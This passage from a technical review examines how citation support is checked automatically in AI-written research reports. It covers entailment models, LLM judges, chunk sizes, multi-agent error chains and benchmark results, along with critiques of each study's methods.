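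A checker may not detect that its source material is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave language models a record of which documents had replaced which, and asked whether a cited document was still in force. When the researchers secretly removed entries from the record, the models caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they did from the documents alone, usually without comment. Labeling the record as unverified or incomplete reversed most of this drop for three of the four models. A cut-off web page is a different kind of gap, but telling the checker that the text is incomplete takes almost no effort and seems worth doing.

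The size of the pieces matters too. Citations to single sentences should be the easiest for people to verify, and several benchmarks require them. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of size by dividing documents into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters answered 585 questions and cited chunks as they wrote, producing 60,976 statements. Since larger chunks contain more text, the paper compared only statements that cited a similar total number of sentences.

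A language model scored each statement's citations for precision, the share of cited chunks with relevant information, and recall, which was 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on whether the chunks together supported the statement fully, partly or not at all. F1 was lowest with one or two sentences per chunk and usually peaked at four to eight. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, the largest model's F1 was 0.39 with two-sentence chunks and 0.77 with eight-sentence chunks. Answers were about equally correct at every chunk size.

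One of their examples resembles the Plankalkül case. A model gave a correct answer about Alberic III but cited only the sentence that named him. The citation failed because the relationship in question appeared in the next sentences. A three-sentence chunk would have passed.

However, part of the measured gain comes from the scoring, which counts a chunk as a good citation if any of it is relevant. If a model cites 16 sentences in a row as eight chunks of two, and only three of the chunks contain anything useful, its precision is 3/8. If it cites the same sentences as one chunk, its precision is 1, although the reader has the same text to search. In the largest model, precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence chunks to 0.85 with sixteen-sentence chunks. Wang and colleagues respond that recall, which this leniency cannot affect, also peaked below the largest available chunk in 15 of 16 comparisons.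 That is good evidence that very large chunks hurt, but it doesn't show how much of the gain from one sentence to eight is real.

The judge is a further source of doubt. Members of the research team labelled 200 statements without knowing the model or chunk size, and the judge's F1 score matched theirs exactly for 81%. Cohen's kappa fell as chunks grew, from 0.78 for one or two sentences to 0.69 for four or eight and 0.64 for 16 or 32. On recall alone it fell from 0.71 to 0.56, so the judge was less reliable at deciding whether large blocks of evidence supported a statement. With roughly 67 statements in each group, the exact values are uncertain. The paper concludes that the judge is stable, and exact matches were about as common for large chunks as for small ones. A second model also agreed with the judge equally well at all sizes, but two models can share the same mistakes.

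The annotators felt that they often had to read beyond the citation when chunks had one or two sentences, and that finding the relevant part became the main work at 16 or more. Giving a checker a short paragraph around the cited sentence would avoid most of both problems and is probably the best default, though the best size in the experiment varied with the task. It was 16 sentences for summaries of government reports and four for questions that combined facts from separate places.

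### Working links, weak support

*Cited but Not Verified*, a recent study of citation support by Onweller and colleagues, combines nearly all of these choices. It tested 14 models, since superseded, as research agents: four from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, two from Google and three open models. For each of 130 research questions drawn from two benchmarks, the agents searched the web and wrote reports with citations. A parser paired each sentence with the citations that covered it, and a program tested whether each link opened. In separate calls, a language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

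The 11 models from the three companies did well on the first two tests, with at least 94% of their links opening and at least 81% of the pages on topic. But the share of sentence-citation pairs that passed the fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 scored 100% for links and 94% for topic, but only 48% for facts. The open models often failed to produce a report with valid citations, and when they did produce one, 24% to 51% of the pairs passed the fact check.

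Onweller and colleagues then limited two of the models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, meaning searches and other actions. More searching went with worse support:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: supported | Claude Opus 4.6: supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

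The paper reports an average drop of about 42%, but this is 42 percentage points, the average of 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and topics stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues explain the decline as information overload, in which a model with many sources mixes up which fact came from which source.

The samples seem smaller than the 130 questions suggest. Every model's rate of successful reports is a multiple of one in thirty (83.3%, 96.7%, 16.7% and so on), which fits 30 questions per model. In the search experiment, Claude's results at ten tool calls could come from as few as 39 citations. Differences of a few points between neighbouring rows therefore mean little, but GPT-5.4's fall from 79% to 17% is much too large to be chance.

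The length of the text the judges read is a more serious concern. The paper says the topic judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. It gives no limit for the fact check, but its pseudocode passes the same page text to both judges, so the same limit may apply. If it does, a page that states its topic at the top and gives the crucial figure after the cutoff would pass the topic test and fail the fact check. This would produce the pattern the study found.

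The results limit how many unsupported verdicts truncation could explain. If the fact check saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page and made no other errors, Claude Opus 4.5's 76.8% pass rate means that those characters contained the support in at least 76.8% of the cases where the full page did. If the same is true of the pages that other models cited, the true rate of support is at most 51% (0.389/0.768) for GPT-5 Mini and 62% for GPT-5.4. Truncation would then explain up to a fifth of GPT-5 Mini's unsupported verdicts, a little over a quarter of GPT-5.4's, and all of Claude Opus 4.5's. If the fact check read whole pages, truncation explains none.

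The same reasoning applies to the search experiment. GPT-5.4 passed 78.6% of the time with two tool calls, so undoing the cut could raise its result at 150 calls from 17% to 21% at most. That maximum would be higher if longer searches led the agent to longer documents with the relevant facts deeper inside, which is plausible. Rerunning the failed checks on full pages would show how many failed because of the cut.

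Other choices in the study also lower the scores. The fact check gives 0 when the page contradicts the claim, when the page omits it, and when the judge is uncertain, so a score of 39% doesn't mean that the other 61% of statements were false or contradicted by their sources. The backward rule may attach a citation to sentences it was never meant to cover, and has more chances to do so in longer reports. The fact check also tests each source separately, so both citations in the first section's two-source trial sentence would fail, although the sources together support it. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the fact check after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they do not report how often it agreed with the reviewers. The study gives strong evidence that a working link to a relevant page is little indication that the page supports the claim, but weaker evidence of how often support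 is missing.

### When agents pass on summaries

In many research systems, the model that writes the report has never read the cited pages. Several agents (separately running models with their own instructions) do the work in stages. A searcher finds pages and extracts or summarises their content, a researcher turns this into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final report from the notes. An error at any stage can reach the final report with a real citation attached.

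Hirsch and colleagues traced such errors in three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They compared what each agent wrote with the input it had received, and sorted the errors into four types. In a hallucination, the input doesn't support what the agent wrote. In the other three, the input supports the text, but the agent relied on material that had no citation, left out the citation, or cited only some of the sources it needed. The table shows the share of sampled sentences or snippets with an error, based on 20 research questions.

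| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, snippets copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | none |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, which writes chapters | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time made the fewest errors. AI-Q's searcher summarised all the pages from a search together and got 62% of its sentences wrong, while the searchers in the other two systems summarised each page separately. The systems also use different models. TrajectoryKit runs a small open model at every stage, and its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it.

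In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest concerned citations. Some errors started earlier, as when the searcher invented a claim that the researcher and the orchestrator both passed on faithfully. A checker that compared the report with the researcher's notes would have approved this claim, because the notes supported it. The checker therefore has to compare the claim with the original source. Citations don't always lead to that source. MS-Agent's reports, for example, sometimes cited the system's own internal notes instead of a web page.

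Hirsch and colleagues took the source text from the system's log instead of downloading the pages again. This avoids paywalls and changed pages, and it shows what the system retrieved. An outside overseer usually has no such log, and a reader who follows the link today may find a different page.

One test of whether shorter chains would help replaced the researcher's notes in AI-Q with snippets copied from the pages. On 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The standard errors on recall were about four points, so that gain could be chance, and the gain in precision is only somewhat more convincing. The measurements also depend on GPT-5 mini's judgments. On 50 AI-Q sentences that people had labeled with one of the four error types, "no issues" or "no citation needed", it chose the same label 76% of the time (kappa 0.62). Two human annotators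 working separately had a kappa of 0.71 on the same task.

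## Entailment models as support checkers

The first widely used support checkers were NLI classifiers, trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral (neither). The model takes the source text as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and returns a probability for each label. The claim passes if the probability of entailment reaches a threshold. For the claim that relapses fell by a third, with source 2 as the premise, a model might return 0.85 for entailment, 0.10 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction, so the claim would pass at a threshold of 0.5.

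Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, a comparison of such methods, chose the threshold that gave the highest value of

√((1 − false acceptance rate) × (1 − false rejection rate))

The invented checker from the first section passed 8 of 20 unsupported claims and flagged 4 of 80 supported ones, so it scores √(0.60 × 0.95) = 0.75. If a stricter threshold passed only 4 unsupported claims but flagged 12 supported ones, the score would rise to √(0.80 × 0.85) = 0.82, although overall agreement with readers would fall from 88% to 84%. An overseer who worries most about missed errors would prefer the stricter threshold, but one with little time to read flagged claims might not.

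Studies of these models mostly report balanced accuracy and ROC AUC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported texts that the checker passes and the share of unsupported texts that it flags. The invented checker scores 77.5%, and a program that passes everything scores 50%. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen supported text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Researchers usually multiply it by 100, so random guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. ROC AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a model with a high AUC can still classify texts badly at a threshold of 0.5.

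### Summaries and the score matrix

Researchers first used NLI models this way to find statements in machine-written summaries that the original article didn't support. Early results were poor. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) cites one study in which ranking summaries by NLI score increased the number of errors, and another in which NLI models reached 52% accuracy on a yes-or-no task. It suggests the models did poorly because they had been trained on single sentences but were now given whole news articles.

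Their example has an article of four sentences and a summary of three, the last of which the article does not support. When the model received both texts whole, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Laban and colleagues then had it score every pair of sentences separately:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
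| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The summary's score is the average of the highest values:

score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

Here Eᵢⱼ is the probability that article sentence i entails summary sentence j, and N is the number of summary sentences. The example gives (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3 = 0.67. Without the third sentence, the average would be 0.985.

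Averaging can hide an error. Here the average of 0.67 is above a threshold of 0.5 even though a third of the summary is unsupported. Taking the lowest of the three values instead would give 0.04. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (2023) compared the two rules on a similar model and favoured the average, arguing that it smooths out the model's mistakes, while taking the lowest value lets one wrongly low score fail the whole text. A citation checker can avoid this choice by reporting each sentence's highest value separately, which also gives overseers the sentence-by-sentence verdicts they want.

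On six sets of labelled summaries, the max-then-average rule had a balanced accuracy of 72.1%. A variant with a small trained layer, which uses all the scores in a column instead of only the highest, reached 74.4%. An NLI model that was given each article whole reached 61.3%.

Splitting the text helped less than this comparison suggests. Laban and colleagues also varied the size of the pieces. For a model trained on one general NLI dataset, the rule's accuracy rose from 56.4% with whole texts to 70.3% with sentence pairs. For a model also trained on VitaminC, a dataset built from revisions to Wikipedia pages, accuracy was 72.1% both ways, so splitting didn't help once the model had better training data. With the trained layer, single sentences, pairs of sentences and paragraphs from the article all scored between 74.3% and 74.7%, so a checker loses little accuracy by giving the model a short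 paragraph.

### Checking by question and answer

An alternative method turns the claim into questions. For the claim "The trial enrolled 200 patients", a program generates the question "How many patients did the trial enrol?", whose answer in the claim is "200". A separate model answers the question from the source alone, and the program compares the two answers. It repeats this for other parts of the claim and combines the results.

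This makes the verdict easy to explain, but it is slow. On one graphics processor, the two question-based programs that Laban and colleagues timed handled 23 and 34 news articles a minute, against about 430 for their own method. Question-based checking can also miss errors that few of the questions touch. In an example from Honovich and colleagues, the source text reported that French police had questioned a presidential candidate and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. The generated summary said the claims were that she "worked illegally". Most questions drawn from the summary had the same answer in both texts, so the summary got a high score.

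### TRUE and AlignScore

Honovich and colleagues examined how often such methods judge a single text correctly. Earlier studies had mostly measured whether a method ranked whole summarisation systems as people did, which gives little information about the accuracy of individual verdicts. The team collected 11 datasets of summaries, chatbot replies, paraphrases and factual claims, reduced the human labels to yes or no, and tested 12 methods. They made their own NLI model by further training T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, on the Adversarial NLI dataset.

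T5-11B had an average AUC of 81.5. The rule from SummaC scored 81.4, the best question-based method 80.7, and the next method 72.2. Averaging the top three methods' scores for each text gave 86.0, so the methods made partly different mistakes. These averages leave out two datasets that overlap with the SummaC model's training data. With the best threshold for each dataset, T5-11B gave the right yes-or-no answer 74.7% of the time. This slightly overstates its accuracy, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same texts.

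Of 80 texts that the three best methods all appeared to misjudge, 35 had the wrong human label, compared with 10 of 100 texts picked at random. In one real mistake, all three methods accepted a generated text that called "philately" a French word, although the source explained that it is the English version of one.

TRUE's texts were also much shorter than most cited web pages. In six of the 11 datasets the typical source was under 45 words, and in the other five, all based on news, it was between about 290 and 550 words. All three methods did worse on sources longer than 200 words, though T5-11B still had an AUC above 82.5 on the group with the longest sources.

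AlignScore (2023) handles long sources by splitting them into chunks of about 350 tokens. It scores each claim sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages those scores, as SummaC does with single source sentences. It runs on RoBERTa, a much smaller encoder (a model that reads text and returns scores or labels but does not write). Its training data consists of 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks, including NLI, question answering and paraphrase detection.

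Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, found that small changes in how names and numbers were written could mislead AlignScore. When a source gave the elevations of the Blue Ridge Mountains as about 2,000 feet, AlignScore gave the claim "2,000 ft" a score of 0.98 and the claim "2000 ft" a score of 0.02. It also gave 0.97 to a claim that misspelled Archduchess Marie Louise as "Mari Louze". They trained a new model on about a tenth of the data, after removing bad examples and adding others with altered names and numbers. The average AUC across four benchmarks rose from 79.6 to 83.1.

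Their results also show how much such scores depend on the test. AlignScore had an AUC of 98.3 on a set of paraphrases and 94.9 on a set of factual claims, both from collections it had trained on. On AttrScore, which labels whether a passage supports an answer to a question and so comes closest to citation checking, it scored 62.7, and the new model scored 66.3. Part of the drop may come from the researchers entering the answer as the claim without its question, since a bare name or date is hard for any checker to judge. On long academic papers, AlignScore's results ranged from 59.4 to 75.2, with no clear difference between papers of up to 4,000 tokens and up to 16,000. These figures are now dated, but they are a reason not to treat a high benchmark average as a forecast for a new kind of source.

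### AutoAIS

Late in 2022, two groups that included Google researchers began to use the TRUE model in place of AIS annotators, and the method became known as AutoAIS. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, used it to develop a system that looks for evidence after a language model has written a text, then edits the text to agree with what it found. The system attaches up to five snippets of evidence to the text. Their formula is the one from SummaC, with snippets in place of article sentences:

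auto-AIS = average over sentences s of (highest NLI(e, s) over snippets e)

The program decontextualises each sentence before scoring it.

Bohnet and colleagues used AutoAIS in their study of question answering, where each answer cites one Wikipedia paragraph. The paragraph is the premise, and the question and answer form the hypothesis. An answer counts as attributable if it scores 0.5 or more. The paper describes the model as a T5-11B trained on six NLI-type datasets, not including the Adversarial NLI set used in *TRUE*. "The TRUE model" in later papers can therefore mean a different checker from the one that scored 81.5.

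Both studies also had people judge the same outputs. The table gives percentages, and the RARR rows cover texts before editing.

| Text judged | AutoAIS | Human AIS |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed QA: search first, then answer | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Attributed QA: answer first, then neural search | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Attributed QA: answer first, then keyword search | 41.9 | 48.6 |
| Attributed QA: answer and web page from memory | 41.5 | 46.0 |
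| RARR: factual passages | 45.6 | 35.4 |
| RARR: reasoning steps | 37.6 | 24.5 |
| RARR: chatbot replies | 18.8 | 13.2 |

In Attributed QA, AutoAIS scores had a system-level Pearson correlation of 0.96 with human scores, compared with only 0.45 for matching the answer against a reference answer. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

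Bohnet and colleagues found that the correlation between the two sets of ratings was "much lower and more variable" when compared question by question, and they advised against reading much into individual scores. They gave no figure, and neither did Gao and colleagues, who wrote only that the NLI model correlates well with AIS. The closest substitute for a claim-level correlation is the 74.7% accuracy that *TRUE* reports for a related model on mostly short texts.

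Despite the 0.96, AutoAIS can mislead when comparing systems. Two systems in Attributed QA used the same language model to write answers and differed only in how they searched for a supporting paragraph. AutoAIS scored the keyword-search system at 42.8% and the neural-search system at 48.5%, while people scored them at 47.8% and 49.4%. Neural search gained 5.7 points by AutoAIS but only 1.6 by human rating, and 1.6 points is about the size of the standard error on each human score. A developer relying on AutoAIS alone would have been overconfident that neural search was better.

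In RARR the errors went the other way. Gao and colleagues report 18 pairs of scores, covering three editing systems on three kinds of text before and after editing, and AutoAIS is higher than the human score in 17 of them, once by 21 points. This may be partly because the formula averages raw probabilities, so an unsupported sentence that gets 0.2 still adds to the total, whereas annotators give it nothing. Taking the highest score over several snippets also gives an unsupported sentence several chances to pass. The automatic scores were still good at ranking systems. After editing, they agreed with people on which of two systems was better in eight of nine comparisons.

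The weakness at claim level shows when a system uses AutoAIS to choose its own citations. Bohnet and colleagues had AutoAIS pick the best of 50 retrieved paragraphs for each answer. This improved human ratings, but by less than the relation between AutoAIS and human scores would predict. The highest-scoring paragraph was sometimes one the model had overrated, and choosing the top of 50 makes that more likely. The researchers therefore reported only human scores for these systems, and any evaluation in which the checker helped choose the citations should do the same.

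### What changes with citations

A checker for summaries receives the article that the summariser worked from. A citation, however, points to one source among many, and the system may have written the claim from another source or from its training. A citation checker will therefore often receive a source unrelated to the claim, in which case the correct verdict is neutral.

The usual score keeps only the probability of entailment, so a claim that the source contradicts, a claim that belongs to another source and a claim whose evidence was cut off all get a low number. Laban and colleagues found that adding the probabilities of contradiction and neutral did not improve their main model, which had an accuracy of 74.4% with entailment alone and 74.0% with all three. But their labels were only yes or no, so the test did not measure whether the extra probabilities help separate contradicted claims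 from those the source leaves open. An overseer who wants to make that distinction needs the probability of contradiction, which the model already calculates and the checker discards.

Neutral also covers sentences that make no factual claim. An NLI model treats everything in the hypothesis as something the premise must establish. Honovich and colleagues found that this caused errors in 10 of the 62 chatbot replies they examined by hand. One of these replies opened with "I've never heard of stamps" and then defined philately correctly. Similar phrases in a research report, such as "surprisingly" or "one of the more interesting trials", can cause a strict model to reject a well-supported sentence.

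When a sentence cites several sources and the checker keeps the highest entailment score, the sentence passes only if one source entails all of it, so the two-source trial claim would fail.

Sources are also longer, and may not fit in a model's input. The T5-11B model in *TRUE* accepted at most 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, for the premise and claim together. Some encoders accept only 512 tokens. Truncating a source to fit pushes verdicts towards neutral.

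Splitting the source into pieces avoids the limit but makes false acceptances more likely. Suppose each irrelevant sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above the threshold. The news articles in the SummaC speed test had about 33 sentences, so the chance of at least one such error per claim is 1 − 0.999³³, or 3%. For a report of 500 sentences it is 39%. A threshold that works for news articles can therefore be too lenient for long reports. The calculation assumes independent errors, and in practice the model will err more often on sentences about the same subject as the claim.

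Thresholds are harder to set for citations. Laban and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each dataset, but an overseer checking a new research agent usually has no labelled examples and so falls back on 0.5.

### Cost, successors and current uses

These models spread because anyone could run one on their own hardware with no fee per claim, and because their results were repeatable. The same weights give the same score to the same pair of texts, so another group can check a published result years later. This isn't guaranteed with a language model behind a company's interface, since the provider can change or withdraw it. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) reviewed automatic measures of text quality in general and found that large language models often agree with people more closely than older measures do, but are slower,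 cost more and can change their scores when the prompt changes.

Most of the 2025 and 2026 studies of citation support described so far used a language model as the judge. *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) used both an entailment model and a language model to evaluate a method that writes answers by combining source sentences step by step, recording the citations at each step. Citation recall and precision were measured with AutoAIS for answers based on short Wikipedia passages, and with GPT-4o for a second dataset whose sources were too long for AutoAIS. A baseline system had a citation F1 of 62.7 on the first dataset and 55.4 on the second, but because the judges differed, the scores don't show how much of the difference comes from the system. For a third dataset, of news summaries, the paper's text names GPT-4o as the judge, but the results table is labelled AutoAIS.

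Small encoders remain in use in studies that need many verdicts but have little computing power. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested a research agent running a 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop. The agent wrote cited answers to 63 research questions under eight set-ups, and an NLI model based on the encoder DeBERTa-v3 judged whether the sources supported the cited claims. As in SummaC, each claim received its highest entailment score over successive windows of the source, and the threshold for passing was 0.5. The share of cited claims that passed rose from 45% to 58% when the agent was given 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400.

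Chaganti made two checks that any study with such a judge could copy. Varying the threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 changed the percentages, but the improvement remained at every setting. Rescoring every claim with HHEM-2.1-Open, a small checker that Vectara built to detect unsupported statements, also confirmed the improvement. Under the first judge, the agent's claims were almost equally well supported whether it had the right papers or only those its search had found. Under HHEM, the two levels of support matched only approximately.

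No human rated the claims, so the 58% reflects only this judge's scoring and may be far from the share that a reader would accept. The improvement is more reliable, but it has another possible explanation. A small model that sees more of a source may copy its wording more closely, and an NLI model easily classifies a near-copy as supported. If HHEM, the second judge, also favours near-copies, its scores would not reveal this effect. A few hundred human verdicts, split between the short and long settings, would settle the question.

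Chaganti also writes that small checkers such as HHEM and MiniCheck match large judges at a fraction of the cost. Seo and colleagues' relabelling lowered MiniCheck's rank, which is evidence against this claim. Running a small checker over every claim and sending doubtful cases to a larger model or a person would keep most of the saving, provided that the small checker's mistakes have scores near the threshold. Some mistakes do not, as in the "2000 ft" example, which scored 0.02.

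## Language models as support judges

An entailment model returns scores for a fixed set of labels, while a large language model follows instructions in plain language. A developer can therefore tell it what counts as support, ask it to explain its judgments and give it a long source. A developer can make such a checker, called an LLM judge, by writing a prompt for a general-purpose model or by fine-tuning a model, which continues its training on examples of supported and unsupported claims.

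### The instruction and the labels

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, gave eight models the same typical prompt. It gives the model the role of an expert fact-checker, along with the claim, the web address and the text of the page. The model must consider whether the page contains the claim's facts, numbers and dates, whether the claim and page are consistent, and whether anything contradicts the claim. It returns 1 if the page supports the facts, or 0 if the page contradicts them, lacks them or leaves them unverifiable, along with a short rationale.

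The prompt is much shorter than the AIS guidelines and doesn't specify how much the model may infer. In the trial example, "by a third" follows from source 2 but isn't stated there, so a judge could return either answer and still follow the prompt. The prompt also has no rule for surnames, rounding or loose paraphrase, so each model handles these in its own way.

*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses three labels instead of two to separate contradictions from missing evidence. An answer is "attributable" if the source fully supports it, "extrapolatory" if the source lacks the information, and "contradictory" if the source conflicts with it. A prompt in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) offers four labels: supportive, insufficient, contradictory and irrelevant.

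Prompt wording can greatly change the results. Yue and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 242 answers from Microsoft's New Bing search engine. It chose the correct one of the three labels 45% of the time with a prompt written for citation checking and 62% of the time with one that presented the task as natural-language inference. They suggest the second prompt probably worked better because the model's training included similar tasks.

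Making a prompt stricter mostly trades one kind of error for another. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested several prompts on GPT-3.5. One told it to break the claim down and verify each step, another also told it to check every detail strictly, and a third added an instruction to make necessary inferences. Overall scores barely changed, but the balance between false acceptances and false rejections shifted. Adding the user's question or the full answer to the input didn't help either. When given the question, the model sometimes rejected a well-supported claim because the claim didn't answer it.

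### Reasoning steps and sub-checks

Asking a model to reason before it answers, known as chain-of-thought prompting, helped more. On four of the datasets in AttributionBench, it raised GPT-4's average macro-F1 from 67.2 to 73.3, and on three others from 78.0 to 78.9. It also made GPT-4 stricter. On the statements from Liu and colleagues' audit of search engines, its false acceptance rate fell from 66% to 39%, while its false rejection rate rose from 7% to 17%.

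In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) prescribe the steps the judge follows. At the job-search company Indeed, where they work, a language model writes text about applicants and a judge checks it against the applicants' résumés. The prompt tells the judge to list each claim about the applicant, look for evidence, and label the claim "verified", "fabricated" or "not found". The judge answers yes if every claim is verified and no if any is fabricated. All of this happens in one call, so it takes little more computation than a plain question. The abbreviated prompt in the paper doesn't specify an answer when some claims are "not found" but none are "fabricated", so the judge's answers in those cases are likely to be unpredictable.

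On 476 human-labeled samples, GPT-4.1-mini verified claims about applicants with 88.1% accuracy using these sub-checks, up from 80.5% with a single overall question. Accuracy at judging whether the text mentioned relevant skills rose by ten points. Accuracy rose by less than three points on two easier criteria and fell on two others, from 95.6% to 82.1% and from 100% to 91.4%. Qi and colleagues attribute the drops to outdated human labels, and a review confirmed such labels for 67 samples. But the two drops add up to about 105 verdicts, so some of the loss may be due to the sub-checks being too strict.

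The written steps also help to show which verdicts to distrust. The probability a model gives to its own answer can be a poor guide. On three public benchmarks, GPT-4.1-mini's probability exceeded 0.999 on at least 99% of samples, so it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. VERDI instead uses a small statistical model to compute a confidence score from how many steps agree with the final verdict, how evenly the claims split, and whether the quotations in the reasoning appear in the source. On Indeed's own data, the answer probability was more informative than on the benchmarks. It beat VERDI's score on one simple criterion, whether the text made any claims about the applicant, but lost on three that required checking facts or relevance. On those three, sending the least confident 17% to 23% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts to a person would have caught 71% to 88% of its errors. The researchers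 chose the cut-off on the same data, so it would probably catch a somewhat smaller share of errors on new data.

This method misses errors in which the reasoning is consistent but wrong. On FEVER, a set of claims paired with Wikipedia passages, 59% of GPT-4.1-mini's errors were of this kind. The method can also lower the confidence score of a correct support judgment. If a judge verifies two details of a claim and correctly rejects the claim because of a third, most of its steps disagree with its verdict.

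### Training a judge on manufactured examples

Fine-tuning requires thousands of labelled pairs of claims and sources, and human labels are expensive. Yue and colleagues therefore reused datasets from fact-checking, entailment and summarisation, and made further examples from question-answering data. In one of these, the question is which apostle had a thorn in his side, and the source is a Wikipedia passage naming Paul. The original answer and source form an attributable example. Changing "Paul" to "Phillip" in the answer, or to "John" in the source, produces a contradictory one. Replacing the passage with an article on the letter thorn produces an extrapolatory one.

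The resulting framework, AttrScore, was tested on the New Bing answers and on 4,000 more simulated examples. On the New Bing answers, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, from 41% to 72%. The best fine-tuned model, with 3 billion parameters, reached 75%, and GPT-4 reached 85% with only a prompt. On the simulated examples, fine-tuned Vicuna scored 66% and GPT-4 at most 60%. The simulated examples resemble the training data, so the New Bing results are a better guide to performance on real citations. However, New Bing ran on GPT-4, so GPT-4 was partly judging its own writing.

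On the New Bing answers, most models did worst on contradictions. GPT-4's F1 was 87 on attributable answers and 45 on contradictory ones. The models most often labeled contradictory answers as attributable. In one case, GPT-4 accepted an average salary of $131,930 as very close to the source's figure of $132,147. It made about 36 errors on this set, 31% of them from overlooking fine details such as dates and figures.

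*MiniCheck* (2024) argues that earlier small checkers failed when a claim contained several facts or when support for one fact was spread over several sentences. Its training data requires a model to handle both. GPT-3.5 first splits a human-written claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, and then writes a document that includes all the sentences and so supports the claim. To make an unsupported example, the program drops one sentence and has GPT-4 write the document again.

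In the trial example, the fact "relapses fell by a third" could become "30% of the controls relapsed" and "20% of the treated patients relapsed". A document with only one of these doesn't support the fact. The program also builds smaller claims from subsets of the facts, so the same claim appears with documents that support it and documents that don't. A model therefore can't learn to recognise unsupported claims by their wording. A second method starts from real documents, has GPT-4 summarise a passage in one sentence, and deletes the passage's sentences one at a time to find which ones are needed to support the summary.

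The researchers produced about 14,000 examples, added 21,000 difficult entailment examples, and fine-tuned Flan-T5, a Google model with 770 million parameters, on the combined set. The paper reports that the fine-tuned model matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost and beat earlier specialised checkers by 4 to 10 points. It did not need a separate step to split claims, which saves a lot of work. FActScore, which splits a text into facts and checks each against five documents, takes 130 to 205 checks for a biography of 110 to 150 words.

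The design has drawbacks for citation checking. GPT-4 wrote the documents and supplied many of the labels, so the small model learned to judge support as GPT-4 does, mistakes included. The synthetic documents average under 200 words, much shorter than most cited pages. Like the entailment checkers, the model scores each source separately and keeps the highest score, so a developer has to join sources that support a claim only when read together.

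### What the first benchmarks found

AttributionBench was an early attempt to compare all these methods on the same data. Li and colleagues took examples from seven datasets, reduced the labels to "attributable" and "not attributable", and balanced them so that half the claims were unsupported. They used 13,322 examples from four datasets for training and kept the other three only for testing. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had a macro-F1 of 77.7 on the familiar datasets and 81.9 on the new ones, which the paper summarizes as about 80%.

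Scores varied widely between datasets. On ExpertQA, which has questions written by specialists in many fields, no model scored above 62, and random guessing would score about 50. On BEGIN, a set of chatbot replies, the best score was 91.5. Fine-tuning helped more than using a larger model. The 770-million-parameter Flan-T5 rose from 57.3 to 73.8 on the datasets familiar from training, above GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought prompting. It is unclear whether this gain carries over to new datasets, because the results list the same scores for Flan-T5 before and after training, evidently a copying error.

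Li and colleagues also read 321 of GPT-3.5's errors. In 66% of them, the model had missed or misread a detail. For example, one source described someone as a leader who "fell out of favor with the regime", and the model accepted the claim that he had become a traitor. When the model wrongly accepted a claim, it had usually overlooked a detail of the claim or inferred too much. When it wrongly rejected one, it had usually misread the source or missed an inference that people find easy.

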